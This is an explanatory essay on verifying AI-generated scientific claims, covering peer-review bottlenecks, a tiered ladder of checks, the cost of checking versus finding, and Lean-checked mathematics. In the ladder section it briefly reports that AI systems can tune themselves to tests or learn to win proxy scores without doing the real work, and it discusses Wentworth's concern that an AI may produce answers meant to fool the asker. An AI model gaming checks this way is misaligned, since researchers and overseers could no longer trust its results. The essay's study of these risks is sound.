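# Is human judgement still needed to verify scientific claims made by AI?

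## What does it take to verify a scientific claim?

Verifying a scientific claim means establishing that it is correct through a check that other researchers accept. The check may be a mathematical proof, an experiment repeated by a second laboratory, a computer test, or an expert's opinion. Until recently, people made nearly all scientific claims and did nearly all the checking. AI systems now write proofs, propose hypotheses, analyse data and draft whole papers, often faster than anyone can read them, and they have also begun to check such work. Journals, universities and funders therefore have to decide how much of the checking still needs a person.

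### Four questions about one claim

Suppose an AI system presents a new method for planning the routes of delivery vans and makes three claims about it. The method is guaranteed never to produce a route more than twice as long as the shortest possible one. In a test on past orders, its routes were 5 per cent shorter than those from the software that most firms use. Vans that follow its routes use 8 per cent less fuel.

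The guarantee, the test result and the fuel saving are three separate claims to verify, because each can be true or false regardless of the other two.

Verification includes checking whether the claim is new. Computer scientists have had route-planning methods with this guarantee since the 1970s, so that part of the claim could be correct and still add nothing to what was known.

Does it matter? Five per cent is a lot of money to a parcel company and very little to a florist with one van.

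Part of verifying a claim is asking whether anyone understands why it holds. If nobody can explain why the routes are shorter, we can't predict whether they would also be shorter in a city with a different street plan.

Verification in the strict sense addresses only whether a claim is correct. *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (Cornelio, Ito and colleagues, 2025) defines it as validating a hypothesis against scientific knowledge, whether theoretical axioms or data. A finding that has passed an accepted check is verified, but it is understood only if people can also explain, defend and contest it. Correctness is also separate from novelty and importance. The claim that some bacteria build arsenic into their molecules was new and would have mattered a great deal, but other laboratories could not reproduce it.

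### How science has answered them

Each field has its own way of verifying claims. Mathematicians write proofs, and other mathematicians check them. In the empirical sciences, the basic check is the experiment, backed by replication, in which an independent group repeats the work to see whether it gets the same result. Physicists rely on mathematical consistency and reproducible experiments, biologists on laboratory tests and observation, and medical researchers on clinical trials and statistics. Cory-Wright points out in *Science's biggest AI challenge isn't discovery* that no single framework covers all these fields.

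Peer review deals with all four questions. A journal editor sends a manuscript to a few specialists, who advise on whether the argument holds, whether the work is new, whether readers will care and whether the explanation makes sense. Reviewers mostly read the manuscript and seldom rerun the experiment or the code. Much of the closer checking happens elsewhere and leaves little record. *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026) gives the example of a paper for which one researcher checks the key lemma, another runs the code and a reading group spots an unfair comparison. The results stay in private notes, referee reports and social media posts, so the next reader has to repeat the checks.

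Scientists take everything else on trust. A biologist who uses a statistical test has rarely proved the theorem behind it, and an engineer who tests the van method will use a digital map that somebody else made. No researcher checks more than a small part of what their work depends on. *Anyone Can Make Knowledge Now, but Who Can Answer for It?* (Saunders, 2026) argues that this was reasonable partly because a manuscript or a proof took months to produce. Whoever had spent those months usually knew its weak points better than anyone and could answer questions about them.

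Scientific verification has never been quick to catch errors. In 1924 the astronomer Walter Adams announced that he had confirmed the gravitational redshift, which Einstein's general relativity predicts. Both his measurements and his theoretical assumptions were flawed. According to Cornelio and colleagues, critics used the episode against Einstein for decades before later experiments corrected the error. It took that long even though this was a single claim by a well-known observer in a field with few papers.

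### AI research agents and the shortage of checking

An AI research agent is a language-model system that carries out at least one stage of research and chooses its own next steps within that stage. Some agents only suggest hypotheses or only review manuscripts. Others, such as FARS (Tang, Sun and colleagues, *FARS*, 2026), run the whole research process. In FARS, one group of agents reads the literature and drafts a proposal, another turns the proposal into an ordered list of experiments, a third runs them on a cluster of 160 graphics processors, and a fourth writes the paper. In its first public run, FARS produced 166 papers on 67 topics in AI research. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (2026) reports that the run lasted a little over 417 hours, or about two and a half hours per paper. More than fifty volunteers then spent about three weeks reviewing the output. They found some strong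 papers, many narrow experiments and some problems of integrity, but did not get to 26 of the papers.

*ScientistTwo* (2026) presents a system that took on 107 research problems from leading machine-learning conferences and improved on the best human result in 80.4 per cent of them, at about $3,800 a problem. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, Gusev and Bernal Neira (2026) took a cruder approach. They gave groups of ordinary coding agents a short description of a field, access to papers and computing tools, and a standing instruction to make correct and useful progress without stopping, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks the agents had produced research notes, draft papers and formal proofs in five areas of optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira found no major scientific error in the part they have checked, but they estimate that a full review would take them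 months.

Beyond the backlog, Gusev and Bernal Neira worry that authors will not have checked their own work. Every publication system assumes that they have, and that reviewers are taking a second look. When one researcher can produce more than they can read, the first check is missing, and Gusev and Bernal Neira argue that no amount of review makes up for it. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. Of those who save time with AI, 46 per cent spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output.

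Cornelio and colleagues (2025) describe a verification bottleneck. AI generates hypotheses quickly and in bulk, but checking them still depends on slow work by specialists, so faster generation alone does little to speed up discovery. Figures since then support this. arXiv, the server on which many scientists post papers before peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026, as Boboris (2026) reports for arXiv in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. The limit doesn't apply to co-authors, so large teams can take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out. October's total was 42,152, another record, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server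 keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

The supply of reviewers has not kept up with submissions. *The Verification Bottleneck* (Achim, 2026) cites data from a large manuscript-submission system in which the share of review invitations that people accept fell from 43 per cent in 2018 to 22 per cent in 2024. The number of invitations more than doubled over the same years, so the number accepted probably held roughly steady. But submissions have grown, with Elsevier alone reporting a rise from 3.5 million in 2024 to more than 4.2 million in 2025.

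If researchers write *k* times as many papers and reviewing capacity stays fixed, each paper gets about 1/*k* of the attention it got before, on average (*The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, 2026). Editors limit the damage by rejecting weak papers quickly and saving reviewers for the promising ones. Achim's paper, an economic model of peer review, explains why this works less well when AI makes papers easier to produce. Editors cannot see quality directly, so they rely on visible features such as a project's scope. Scope used to be a fair guide because weaker researchers found ambitious work too hard to imitate. Once AI makes imitation easier, editors have to demand ever more scope to tell stronger researchers from weaker ones, and reviewers have to spend time examining the additional work. Past a certain point, the total amount of verified knowledge in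 the model stops growing and may fall, even when the editor makes the best possible decisions.

In the same model, if editors could observe quality directly, making research easier to produce would never reduce the amount of verified knowledge and could increase it. The damage therefore comes from the difficulty of telling good work from bad. An easy and reliable check would remove much of that damage, but whether one exists depends on the claim.

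### A ladder of checks

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) ranks the available checks in eight tiers. The ranking depends on whether a pass guarantees that the claim is true and on how hard it is for the system being tested to get a pass it doesn't deserve.

The proof assistant is at the top. It is a program that accepts a proof written in a formal language only if every step follows from the stated assumptions. Lean is the one that appears most often in work on AI. A person or an AI system must first translate the theorem and its proof into the formal language, which mathematicians call formalisation. The check is then mechanical and takes little effort, and confident prose cannot affect the result. However, the program cannot check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. For example, the usual proofs of the van guarantee assume that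 the trip from A to B is as long as the trip from B to A. A formal version with that assumption would pass, but the guarantee could fail on roads with one-way streets. The method also does not carry over to most of science. Cornelio and colleagues observe that the natural sciences have no agreed set of axioms to start from, since even quantum mechanics and the theory of gravity are inconsistent with each other.

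The next step down is an executable test, in which somebody runs a program and compares its output with a known answer or a measured score. An engineer could run the van method on a thousand past days of orders and add up the distances. A pass establishes that the method performed as claimed on those days, but not why. Ding and colleagues point out that a system that has tuned itself to the test data, or seen the answers in advance, gets the same score as one that reasoned soundly.

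Physical measurement comes third, together with simulation. The company sends out the vans and measures the fuel they use. This is valuable because the result does not depend on how persuasively the AI system argued. But the result applies only to the conditions measured, so the company would learn little about a hilly city in January from a trial in a flat one in June. Measurement also leaves the explanation untested. The AI system might attribute the 8 per cent saving to shorter distances when the real cause was fewer turns across oncoming traffic, and the measured fuel use would be the same in either case.

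Two other automatic checks are weaker. The first confirms that a text's sources exist and support it, but a conclusion can be false even when its citations are correct. The second is a score from a model trained to stand in for a real check, but a system under test can learn to get high scores for output that would fail the real check.

Expert judgement ranks only sixth on these criteria because experts can be wrong, and a fluent argument can mislead them but has no effect on whether Lean accepts a proof. But experts can notice problems that the higher-ranked checks miss. A specialist in logistics would ask whether the engineers had tuned the rival software as carefully as their own, and would probably recognise the guarantee from a textbook. The three strongest checks test only correctness, so a proof assistant or fuel gauge cannot show that a method is fifty years old or that nobody needs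 it.

The bottom two tiers rely on the judgement of AI systems. The higher of the two is agreement among several models. Models that share training data can share mistakes, and *Managing Verification Debt* (2026) warns against counting repeated agreement as independent evidence. The lowest tier is a single model's opinion of a piece of work, sometimes its own. Ding and colleagues justify the low rank with evidence that models favour longer answers, answers in certain positions and answers they wrote themselves. That evidence dates from 2023, and models have improved enormously since. In any case, the ladder ranks each check by what a pass guarantees, not by how often it is wrong. Approval from an expert or a model guarantees nothing, and only a direct comparison can show which of the two errs less often.

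One piece of research usually spans several tiers. A paper on the van method could contain a machine-checked guarantee, a test result that anyone can rerun, and a fuel saving from a single trial. Its last paragraph could then claim that the method is a new and better way to run a delivery business, which only somebody's opinion supports. Ding and colleagues think that readers routinely give the weaker claims more credit because the strongest one is well supported. They also find that most work by AI research agents depends heavily on the lower tiers, because proof assistants, decisive tests and laboratory measurements are available for only some of the agents' claims.

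## If only an expert can check the claim, what is the AI system for?

An AI system that produces claims faster than experts can check them is still worth having if checking a claim takes an expert much less time than finding it. If it takes just as long, the system looks pointless, because anyone able to check its claims knows enough not to need it. This is the redundancy problem. As an argument, it runs:

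1. Nobody should rely on a scientific claim from an AI system until someone has checked it.
2. Only an expert in the subject can do the checking.
3. Checking the claim takes as much knowledge and work as finding the result.
4. Therefore the expert could have found the result with the same effort, and the system has saved nothing.

### Testing the premises

Most claims that matter should be checked. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, its AI research agent for mathematics, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. The Decoder reported that 137 of the 200 answers clear enough to grade were fundamentally wrong. Models have improved a good deal since, but a wrong answer can still read much like a right one. The applied mathematician John D. Cook points out in *Automation and Validation* that a system that is right 90 per cent of the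 time is valuable only if its users can tell which 10 per cent is wrong.

People can use an AI system's claim without checking it if an error would do little harm. *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026) models a reader who can ignore a paper, check it, or trust it unchecked. Trusting is better than checking when the chance of an error, multiplied by the damage it would do, is less than the effort of checking. A researcher can safely use an unchecked AI ranking to decide which of thirty papers to read first, but an engineer certifying collision-avoidance software for aircraft needs the AI's claims checked. Even the researcher needs some idea of how often the system errs, so somebody has to check a representative sample of its output.

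Claims that a machine can check do not need an expert. Someone who knows no number theory can run the proof assistant Lean on a finished formal proof, and someone who knows no logistics can add up the length of a delivery route. But most work by AI research agents includes claims that no proof assistant or decisive test covers, and an expert usually has to check those.

The weakest premise is that checking a result takes as much knowledge and work as finding it, because checking can require the same knowledge but less work. The referee of a mathematics paper may know everything its author knew, but reads only the attempt that succeeded, while the author also worked through the ones that failed. So even if only someone who knows as much as the author can check the result, an AI system could save that person a lot of time by producing it.

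### Why checking can be easier than finding

Solving a hard Sudoku can take an hour, but a child can check a finished grid by looking for repeated digits in the nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes. The AI researcher Jason Wei uses this example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). He also uses the example of a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write, though any user can see that it works.

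Factoring also shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check it. To find the two factors of 8,051 by hand, one can divide by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on until the 23rd prime, 83, works. Checking the answer takes one multiplication, 83 by 97. The difference grows with the length of the number. For the numbers that protect internet traffic, a check takes a split second and finding the factors is practically impossible, as Cook (2024) notes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*. Cook's other example, differential equations, is closer to everyday science. Students learn tricks for solving them that their teachers never justify, and this does no harm, because anyone can substitute the proposed solution into the equation and see whether it fits. The same check works whether the solution came from a trick, a guess or an unreliable AI system.

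Computer scientists call the class of such problems NP. A yes-or-no problem is in NP if every "yes" has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's length. The class P contains the problems that a computer can solve from scratch in polynomial time, all of which are also in NP. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, answers to those problems can always be checked quickly, but no method can always find them quickly.

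For the delivery vans, the question "Is there a route through these 60 addresses shorter than 100 kilometres?" is in NP, because anyone who has such a route can add up its length. The claim that a route is the shortest is harder to check, because it is about every other possible route, and nobody knows of a kind of evidence that would settle it quickly in all cases.

### Wentworth's counterexample

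John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), thinks people infer too much from NP, which computer scientists define as the class of problems whose answers are easy to check. In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, he argues that this definition makes it circular to say that checking is easier than finding for problems in NP.

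He offers an example of the opposite, where generating a solution is easy but verifying one is, in general, impossible. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually halts, such as one that prints a word and stops. But no general method can determine, for every program, whether it halts.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments that this has little bearing on delegating work. Someone who asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall might receive one that is 6.0000001 inches tall. Measuring it would take special instruments, but the asker can request a taller pile. Likewise, someone who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in ordinary arithmetic and stops when it finds one. The asker can reject it and request a program that obviously halts. Other commenters added that the asker can insist on a proof that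 the program does its job, since a proof is easy to check even though the question of whether a program does its job may be undecidable.

This reply is good when many different answers would do, but weaker when the question has only one correct answer. A doctor who asks whether a drug shortens an illness can demand a clearer write-up, but collecting the evidence will still take a trial. Someone who rejects every obscure answer will also reject some true ones.

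Wentworth answered that if whoever produces the answer is looking for something that will fool the asker, the asker's feeling that the answer is obvious is no longer much protection. He also thinks that people find reviewing a paper easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. He wrote that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if missing an error carried a death sentence. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers on those terms either, and that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching a bad answer.

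Christiano also distinguished finding a flaw from confirming one. Finding a security hole in software may take weeks, but once someone points it out, others can usually see it. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, have since measured something similar. They gave a fairly weak language model solutions to research-level mathematics problems and scored how well it separated valid from invalid ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions and 0.90 when judging only whether a particular alleged error was real and serious. One commenter pointed out that confirming one flaw after another never establishes that none is left.

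### Buying work one cannot judge

The two men also disagree about how well people can buy things they could not make. Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, expects that if he researched any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard or his fridge, he would usually find a defect that made his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to remove. He didn't know to look for the defect when he bought the object, so the manufacturer had no reason to fix it. Wentworth supposes that Christiano regards such cases as exceptions and therefore expects that people can delegate hard work, including AI safety research, to AI systems.

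One commenter thought that this misstated the other side, and that Christiano and those who agree with him claim only that evaluating something often takes less work than producing something of the same quality. That is also the claim that matters for the redundancy problem. Buying a fridge with a hidden defect is still a better bargain than having to design and build one. Wentworth's examples are a reason to doubt that buyers check thoroughly, but they don't show that checking takes as much work as making.

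Wentworth's argument about ignorant clients comes closer to the redundancy problem. His *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023) starts with a comic sketch in which a client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink. The client doesn't know enough to see that this is impossible. Such a client can't tell good work from bad and won't notice when a project has failed, so trial and error doesn't help. Wentworth concludes that the best solution is for the client to be an expert too.

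But he adds that partial knowledge usually helps, and that a client who knows somewhat more tends to do somewhat better. This weakens the redundancy argument, which assumes that the checker must know as much as the finder. A reviewer of the post argued further that understanding an idea is easier than inventing it, because otherwise a correct solution to a hard problem would convince no more people than an incorrect one. The reviewer's argument is stronger, at least for ideas that come with an explanation. For example, thousands of physicists can follow general relativity, but very few could have thought of it.

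An explanation is not always enough to check a claim. In a comment on the 2024 post, Wentworth imagines reading a paper that links a protein called FoxO to inflammation during skull surgery. He could look for signs of invented data or manipulated statistics, but the text would not contain enough information for him to judge whether the result was right. He concludes that most real-world problems lie outside NP. Another commenter objected that choosing a fridge isn't a computational problem until somebody writes down what makes one fridge better than another. If so, complexity theory helps little in judging how hard most scientific claims are to check, and one has to look at the particular claim.

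### Verifier's law

Wei finds that the difference in difficulty between checking and solving varies enormously by task. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Following someone else's data-processing code can take as long as writing one's own. Some claims are much harder to check than to make. Anyone can propose that people should eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether the diet is good for them would take years.

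Wei is mainly interested in what this means for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a checker scores the attempts, and the training process strengthens whatever led to the high scores. This doesn't work without a checker. Wei concludes that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI system to do it, which he calls verifier's law. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score tracks real quality closely, and the score shows which of two answers is better rather than just passing or failing each.

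Wei's example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons with sides of length one. This problem has all five properties, and Wei predicted that AI would solve every solvable problem of that kind within a few years.

If the law holds, AI should improve fastest at tasks such as programming against a set of tests, and more slowly at judging diets or research plans. Wei expects this uneven progress to produce a "jagged edge of intelligence". This complicates the redundancy problem, because AI systems have had the least useful practice on the claims that most need an expert's judgement. A system's record in mathematics would then be a poor guide to how far a nutritionist should trust it.

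The law is a rule of thumb, and the evidence for it is selective. Wei observes that AI has solved most benchmarks, and that nearly all popular benchmarks are easy to check. But he says a benchmark that was hard to check would struggle to become popular, so this evidence includes few hard-to-check tasks. Skills can also transfer to tasks that a program cannot score. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) recounts that a general-purpose OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The model wrote its proofs in ordinary prose, and former medallists had to grade them.

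People can also make a task easier to check by preparing materials in advance, such as an answer key for a mathematics competition or a good set of test cases for a program. Writing an answer key takes expertise, but people can then use it to check any number of attempts.

### The break-even calculation

Even when checking is much quicker than finding, an AI system can waste an expert's time if too few of its results are valid. Suppose an expert would need *g* = 400 hours to find a certain result unaided, and *r* = 20 hours to review one candidate from an AI system. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid. On average the expert has to review 1/*p* candidates to get one valid result, which takes *r*/*p* hours. The system saves labour only if *r*/*p* is less than *g*, so *p* must be greater than *r*/*g*, which here is 20/400, or 5 per cent.

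| Base rate | Candidates reviewed per valid result | Hours of review | Compared with 400 hours unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 40 | saves 360 |
| 10% | 10 | 200 | saves 200 |
| 5% | 20 | 400 | breaks even |
| 1% | 100 | 2,000 | costs 1,600 more |

So even when checking a claim takes a twentieth of the work of finding it, as it does here, the system can still be worse than useless.

Nie and colleagues derive a more general formula for an expert who sees only the candidates that an automatic filter has let through. The number to review per valid result is

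$$1 + \frac{(1-p)(1-\mathrm{TNR})}{p\,(1-\mathrm{FNR})}$$

where TNR is the true rejection rate, the share of invalid candidates that the filter discards, and FNR is the false rejection rate, the share of valid ones that it discards by mistake. With no filter both rates are zero and the formula reduces to 1/*p*. A good AI filter can therefore make a low base rate affordable.

The expert can also limit the time lost by giving up after one invalid candidate. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who redoes the task unaided after detecting an error. With the numbers above, that means 20 hours of review and then, if the candidate is invalid, 400 hours of work. The expected total is *r* + (1 − *p*)*g*, which is less than *g* under the same condition as before, *p* > *r*/*g*. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the total is 416 hours instead of 2,000. At 10 per cent it is 380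 hours, so giving up early also loses most of the time that reviewing further candidates would save.

Aletheia's own checker discarded most of its responses to 700 Erdős problems. Of the 200 gradable answers that remained, 13 correctly answered the question Erdős had asked, a base rate of 6.5 per cent compared with the hypothetical 5 per cent. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that eight of the 13 already had solutions in the literature, leaving five that seemed new, or 2.5 per cent of the 200. On the illustrative figures for *r* and *g*, the system would have been narrowly worth using if any correct answer counted, but not if only new ones did. These figures are a year old, and base rates depend heavily on which problems people choose.

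The calculation leaves out who does the reviewing. *Bolzano* (2026) describes a system that made 3,800 automated attempts at open mathematical problems and found a few hundred solutions. Its developers sent these to the researchers whose papers the problems came from. Some of those researchers plan to use the results, so they may well have been glad to get them. But whoever runs such a system has little reason to care about the base rate when other people review the output.

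The largest simplification is that the reviewer never errs. Suppose instead that the reviewer accepts every valid result but also accepts one in ten invalid ones. At a base rate of 10 per cent, a hundred candidates contain 10 valid results and 90 invalid ones. The reviewer accepts 9 of the invalid ones, so almost half of the accepted results are wrong. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the reviewer accepts about ten wrong results for every valid one. When reviewers make mistakes, a low base rate can therefore fill a field with errors as well as take up reviewers' time.

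*Counting the Bandages* (2026) compares the time saved by using AI with the errors that users miss, drawing on a study by Dell'Acqua and colleagues. The study gave management consultants a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, a model from 2023. Consultants who used GPT-4 after an introduction to prompting finished 11.5 minutes sooner than those without it, but only 60 per cent of them got the right answer, against 84.5 per cent. That is about 47 minutes saved per extra wrong answer. GPT-4 was therefore worth using on this task only if somebody could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than 47 minutes. For comparison, unaided consultants took about 38 minutes to do the whole task. Current models would do far better, but the same calculation applies to tasks that are beyond them.

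### Results that nobody could have found, and reviews that repeat the work

If no person could have found the result, *g* has no finite value, and review time has to be compared with the value of the result instead of with the time unaided work would take. Measured in hours, Kuhle's condition is that a reader should check a paper instead of ignoring it if the chance that it is correct is at least the time needed to check it divided by the time a correct result is worth. If a field would spend 10,000 hours to have the answer, a 20-hour review is worthwhile at any base rate above 0.2 per cent. At a base rate of 1 per cent, the 2,000 hours of review would be far too many for an expert who could have done the work in 400, but they are well below the 10,000 hours the answer is worth to the field.

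*FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) tested five AI systems on 68 open Erdős problems, each of which would have earned a human solver a paper in a high-level journal. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or about 3 per cent. Every solution had to pass a formal check, so mathematicians didn't have to read through the failures. Mathematicians had left both problems open, so those who check the two proofs have no reason to call the system redundant on the ground that they could have found the proofs themselves.

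The redundancy problem is real when reviewing a result means producing it again. If *r* is also 400 hours, the threshold *r*/*g* is 100 per cent, and even a system that is always right saves no time if someone has to check it. This can happen with a statistical analysis whose conclusion depends on dozens of small decisions about which records to drop and how to fill in missing values. To be sure of the conclusion, a reviewer has to make those decisions independently and see whether the answer changes.

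*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) argues that written papers make claims harder to check. A reader has to pick out each claim, find the evidence for it, work out the unstated assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claim. A human author had most of that structure in mind but left it out of the prose, whereas an AI system may have written the prose without it. Every reader who checks the paper has to reconstruct it again. Ma proposes that authors do this work once and publish the structure alongside the paper.

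Experiments are a different case, because a human idea needs the same test as an AI one. An AI system can propose a diet in seconds, but a trial of it will take years, just as it would for a nutritionist's diet. The AI system is therefore most useful if its proposals succeed more often. If a trial takes 1,000 hours of work and one in ten of the nutritionists' ideas succeeds, each success takes 10,000 hours on average. An AI system whose ideas succeed one time in five would halve that, even though it does none of the testing. If its ideas succeed no more often than theirs, it saves them only the few hours it takes to think of a diet.

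## Can a proof checker replace the human judge in mathematics?

A proof checker can replace the human judge in checking whether a proof is correct. People still have to decide whether the theorem is the one they wanted, whether it is new, whether it matters and who deserves the credit, and they may also want to understand it. This has become a large job. In October 2026 alone, OpenAI released AI-written work on 372 mathematical problems, much of it machine-checked and none of it peer-reviewed.

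### What Lean guarantees

In the proof assistant Lean, a person or an AI system writes definitions, a theorem that uses them, and a proof. Lean expands the proof into a complete argument in elementary steps. A small part of the program, the kernel, then checks whether each step follows from the definitions, from theorems it has already accepted, or from an axiom. If any step fails, the kernel rejects the proof.

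Every proof has to pass the proof checker's kernel, so nobody has to trust the author. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), an analysis by the software company noze, points out that it makes no difference whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof. According to Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, the check establishes the formal statement, given the axioms and assumptions behind it.

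Most formal mathematics builds on Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that rests on three axioms. Roughly, they state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that one can treat related objects as a single object. Most mathematicians use all three without questioning them. But an author can add other axioms, even the theorem to be proved. An author can also write the word `sorry` in place of a missing proof, and Lean will give a warning but let later steps use the result. Finally, an author can hand a long calculation to Lean's compiler. The reader then has to trust the compiler as well as the kernel, and the compiler is a much larger program. All of this is easy to detect, because a single command lists every axiom behind a theorem and shows whether the proof relies on `sorry` or the compiler.

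The kernel could contain a bug, but it is small enough for people to examine closely, and anyone can run the same proof through a second, independently written kernel.

### A valid proof of the wrong theorem

A whole number is perfect if it equals the sum of its divisors other than itself. For example, 6 is perfect because 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Mathematicians searched for centuries for an odd perfect number without finding one. These few lines of Lean prove that one exists:

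```lean
def IsPerfect (n : ℕ) : Prop := ∑ d ∈ n.divisors, d = n

theorem odd_perfect_exists : ∃ n : ℕ, Odd n ∧ IsPerfect n :=
  ⟨1, odd_one, by simp [IsPerfect]⟩
```

The first line defines a perfect number and the next states the theorem. The last line gives 1 as the example. It is odd, and its only divisor is 1, so its divisors add up to 1. The kernel correctly accepts the proof because the theorem is true as written. The mistake is in the definition, which should have excluded the number itself from its divisors. With `properDivisors` in place of `divisors`, the sum for 1 is zero and the proof fails.

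Trying the definition on a known case is a good way to catch such mistakes. Under the faulty definition, the divisors of 6 add up to 12, so nobody could prove that 6 is perfect.

Errors like this happen in practice. In 2022 OpenAI published machine-written proofs of school-level problems. One problem involved two functions, *f* and *g*, but a typing error in the formal version gave *g*'s formula to *f*, which made the problem much easier. A reader spotted the error. Polu (2022), replying for OpenAI on a Lean forum, agreed that the statement was wrong but said that the proof was still valid for the statement as typed, and that this had happened before.

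*LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected more serious cases from research projects. One theorem was about a running total of random gains and losses, such as a gambler's winnings in a fair game. It assumed that the next gain is zero on average, given everything known so far. The faulty version also required the next gain to be already known. A known gain that is zero on average must be zero, so the theorem applied only to gamblers who never won or lost anything. The proof was valid, but the developers later corrected the definition. Trying to construct one gambler who meets the conditions and wins something would have exposed the problem.

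Such errors are hard to see because a theorem's meaning depends on definitions in many files. Qiu and colleagues mention a project on Brownian motion, the random jitter of small particles, whose main theorem depends on 227 linked items. Most of them only help with the proof. A sorting program picks out 14 that a reader needs to examine to know what the theorem means.

### From nine mathematicians to twelve statements

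OpenAI's releases in 2026 show how quickly the human share of the checking has shrunk. In May the company announced a result on the unit distance problem. Paul Erdős had asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Most mathematicians believed that a square grid gave close to the maximum. An OpenAI model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> such pairs for some fixed positive δ, which is more than the grid has once *n* is large enough. The mathematician Will Sawin later showed that δ can be 0.014.

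The proof was 18 pages of ordinary prose with no formal version. OpenAI had outside mathematicians check it, and nine of them, including Alon and Bloom, signed a companion paper, *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. It gives what they call a "short, digested, human-verified" account of the argument, traces the crucial ideas to earlier mathematicians, and includes personal reflections from each of the nine on the result. The paper therefore covered correctness, credit, importance and understanding together. But this took nine leading mathematicians for one result. At that rate, the problems in the October release would have needed more than 3,300 reviewers, counting repeat reviewers each time they served.

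The August release relied on Lean instead. It contained ten results on problems that had been stuck for at least a decade, in areas from group theory to cryptography. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding all ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the company's public prices. People then prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model formalised the arguments. OpenAI takes responsibility for their correctness.

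Quartz (2026) reported that the proofs contained no `sorry`, and correctly concluded that Lean had verified every step. But the absence of `sorry` does not show that the formal theorems are the famous problems. A reader has to check that by reading the statements. The manuscript is 249 pages long, but noze found that OpenAI had listed the twelve main results in one file, with the name and location of each formal statement. OpenAI had marked the review status as "agent-reviewed", which means that AI agents had looked at the work but peer review had not begun.

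Twelve statements are much quicker to check than 249 pages, though the reader still needs expertise. One of the August results constructs a group that is not "sofic", meaning that finite permutations cannot approximate it. Only someone who knows the subject can tell whether the formal definition of "sofic" is right, but that person no longer has to follow the proof, which is usually the longest part of the job.

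Proof checking largely removes the redundancy problem for formal proofs. In the earlier example, the expert took 20 hours to review each candidate, so an AI system that produced too few valid ones wasted the expert's time. Lean rejects every invalid proof before the expert sees it. If reading the statement and its definitions takes two hours, the expert spends about two hours per valid result, however many attempts failed first. This assumes that the person who asked the question set the statement in advance. If the AI system also writes the statement, Lean will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem.

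### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, each result took on average about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive chatbot service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the problems as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and OpenAI released manuscripts on roughly one in eleven of them.

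Reports differ on how much of this Lean has checked. Leech and colleagues give 42 per cent and seem to mean problems, while Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* gives about a third of the results. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which relays a report by The Verge, states that OpenAI had formalised 300 main results out of 719 manuscripts, or 41.7 per cent. There were originally 722 manuscripts, but OpenAI had withdrawn three. The 42 per cent is therefore a share of manuscripts, and it cannot be converted into a share of problems because some problems have several manuscripts.

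OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts within a day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two used a construction that depended on it. By 10 October, OpenAI had also repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for mathematics at this level. The proof checker's kernel would have rejected a formal proof containing the sign error. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

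An error in an unformalised paper can also spread to other papers. The release includes a 62-page argument that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question is a version of a problem David Hilbert posed in 1900. The argument had no formal proof and relied on two other manuscripts in the release, which nobody had confirmed either. To be sure of the result, a specialist would have had to check all three.

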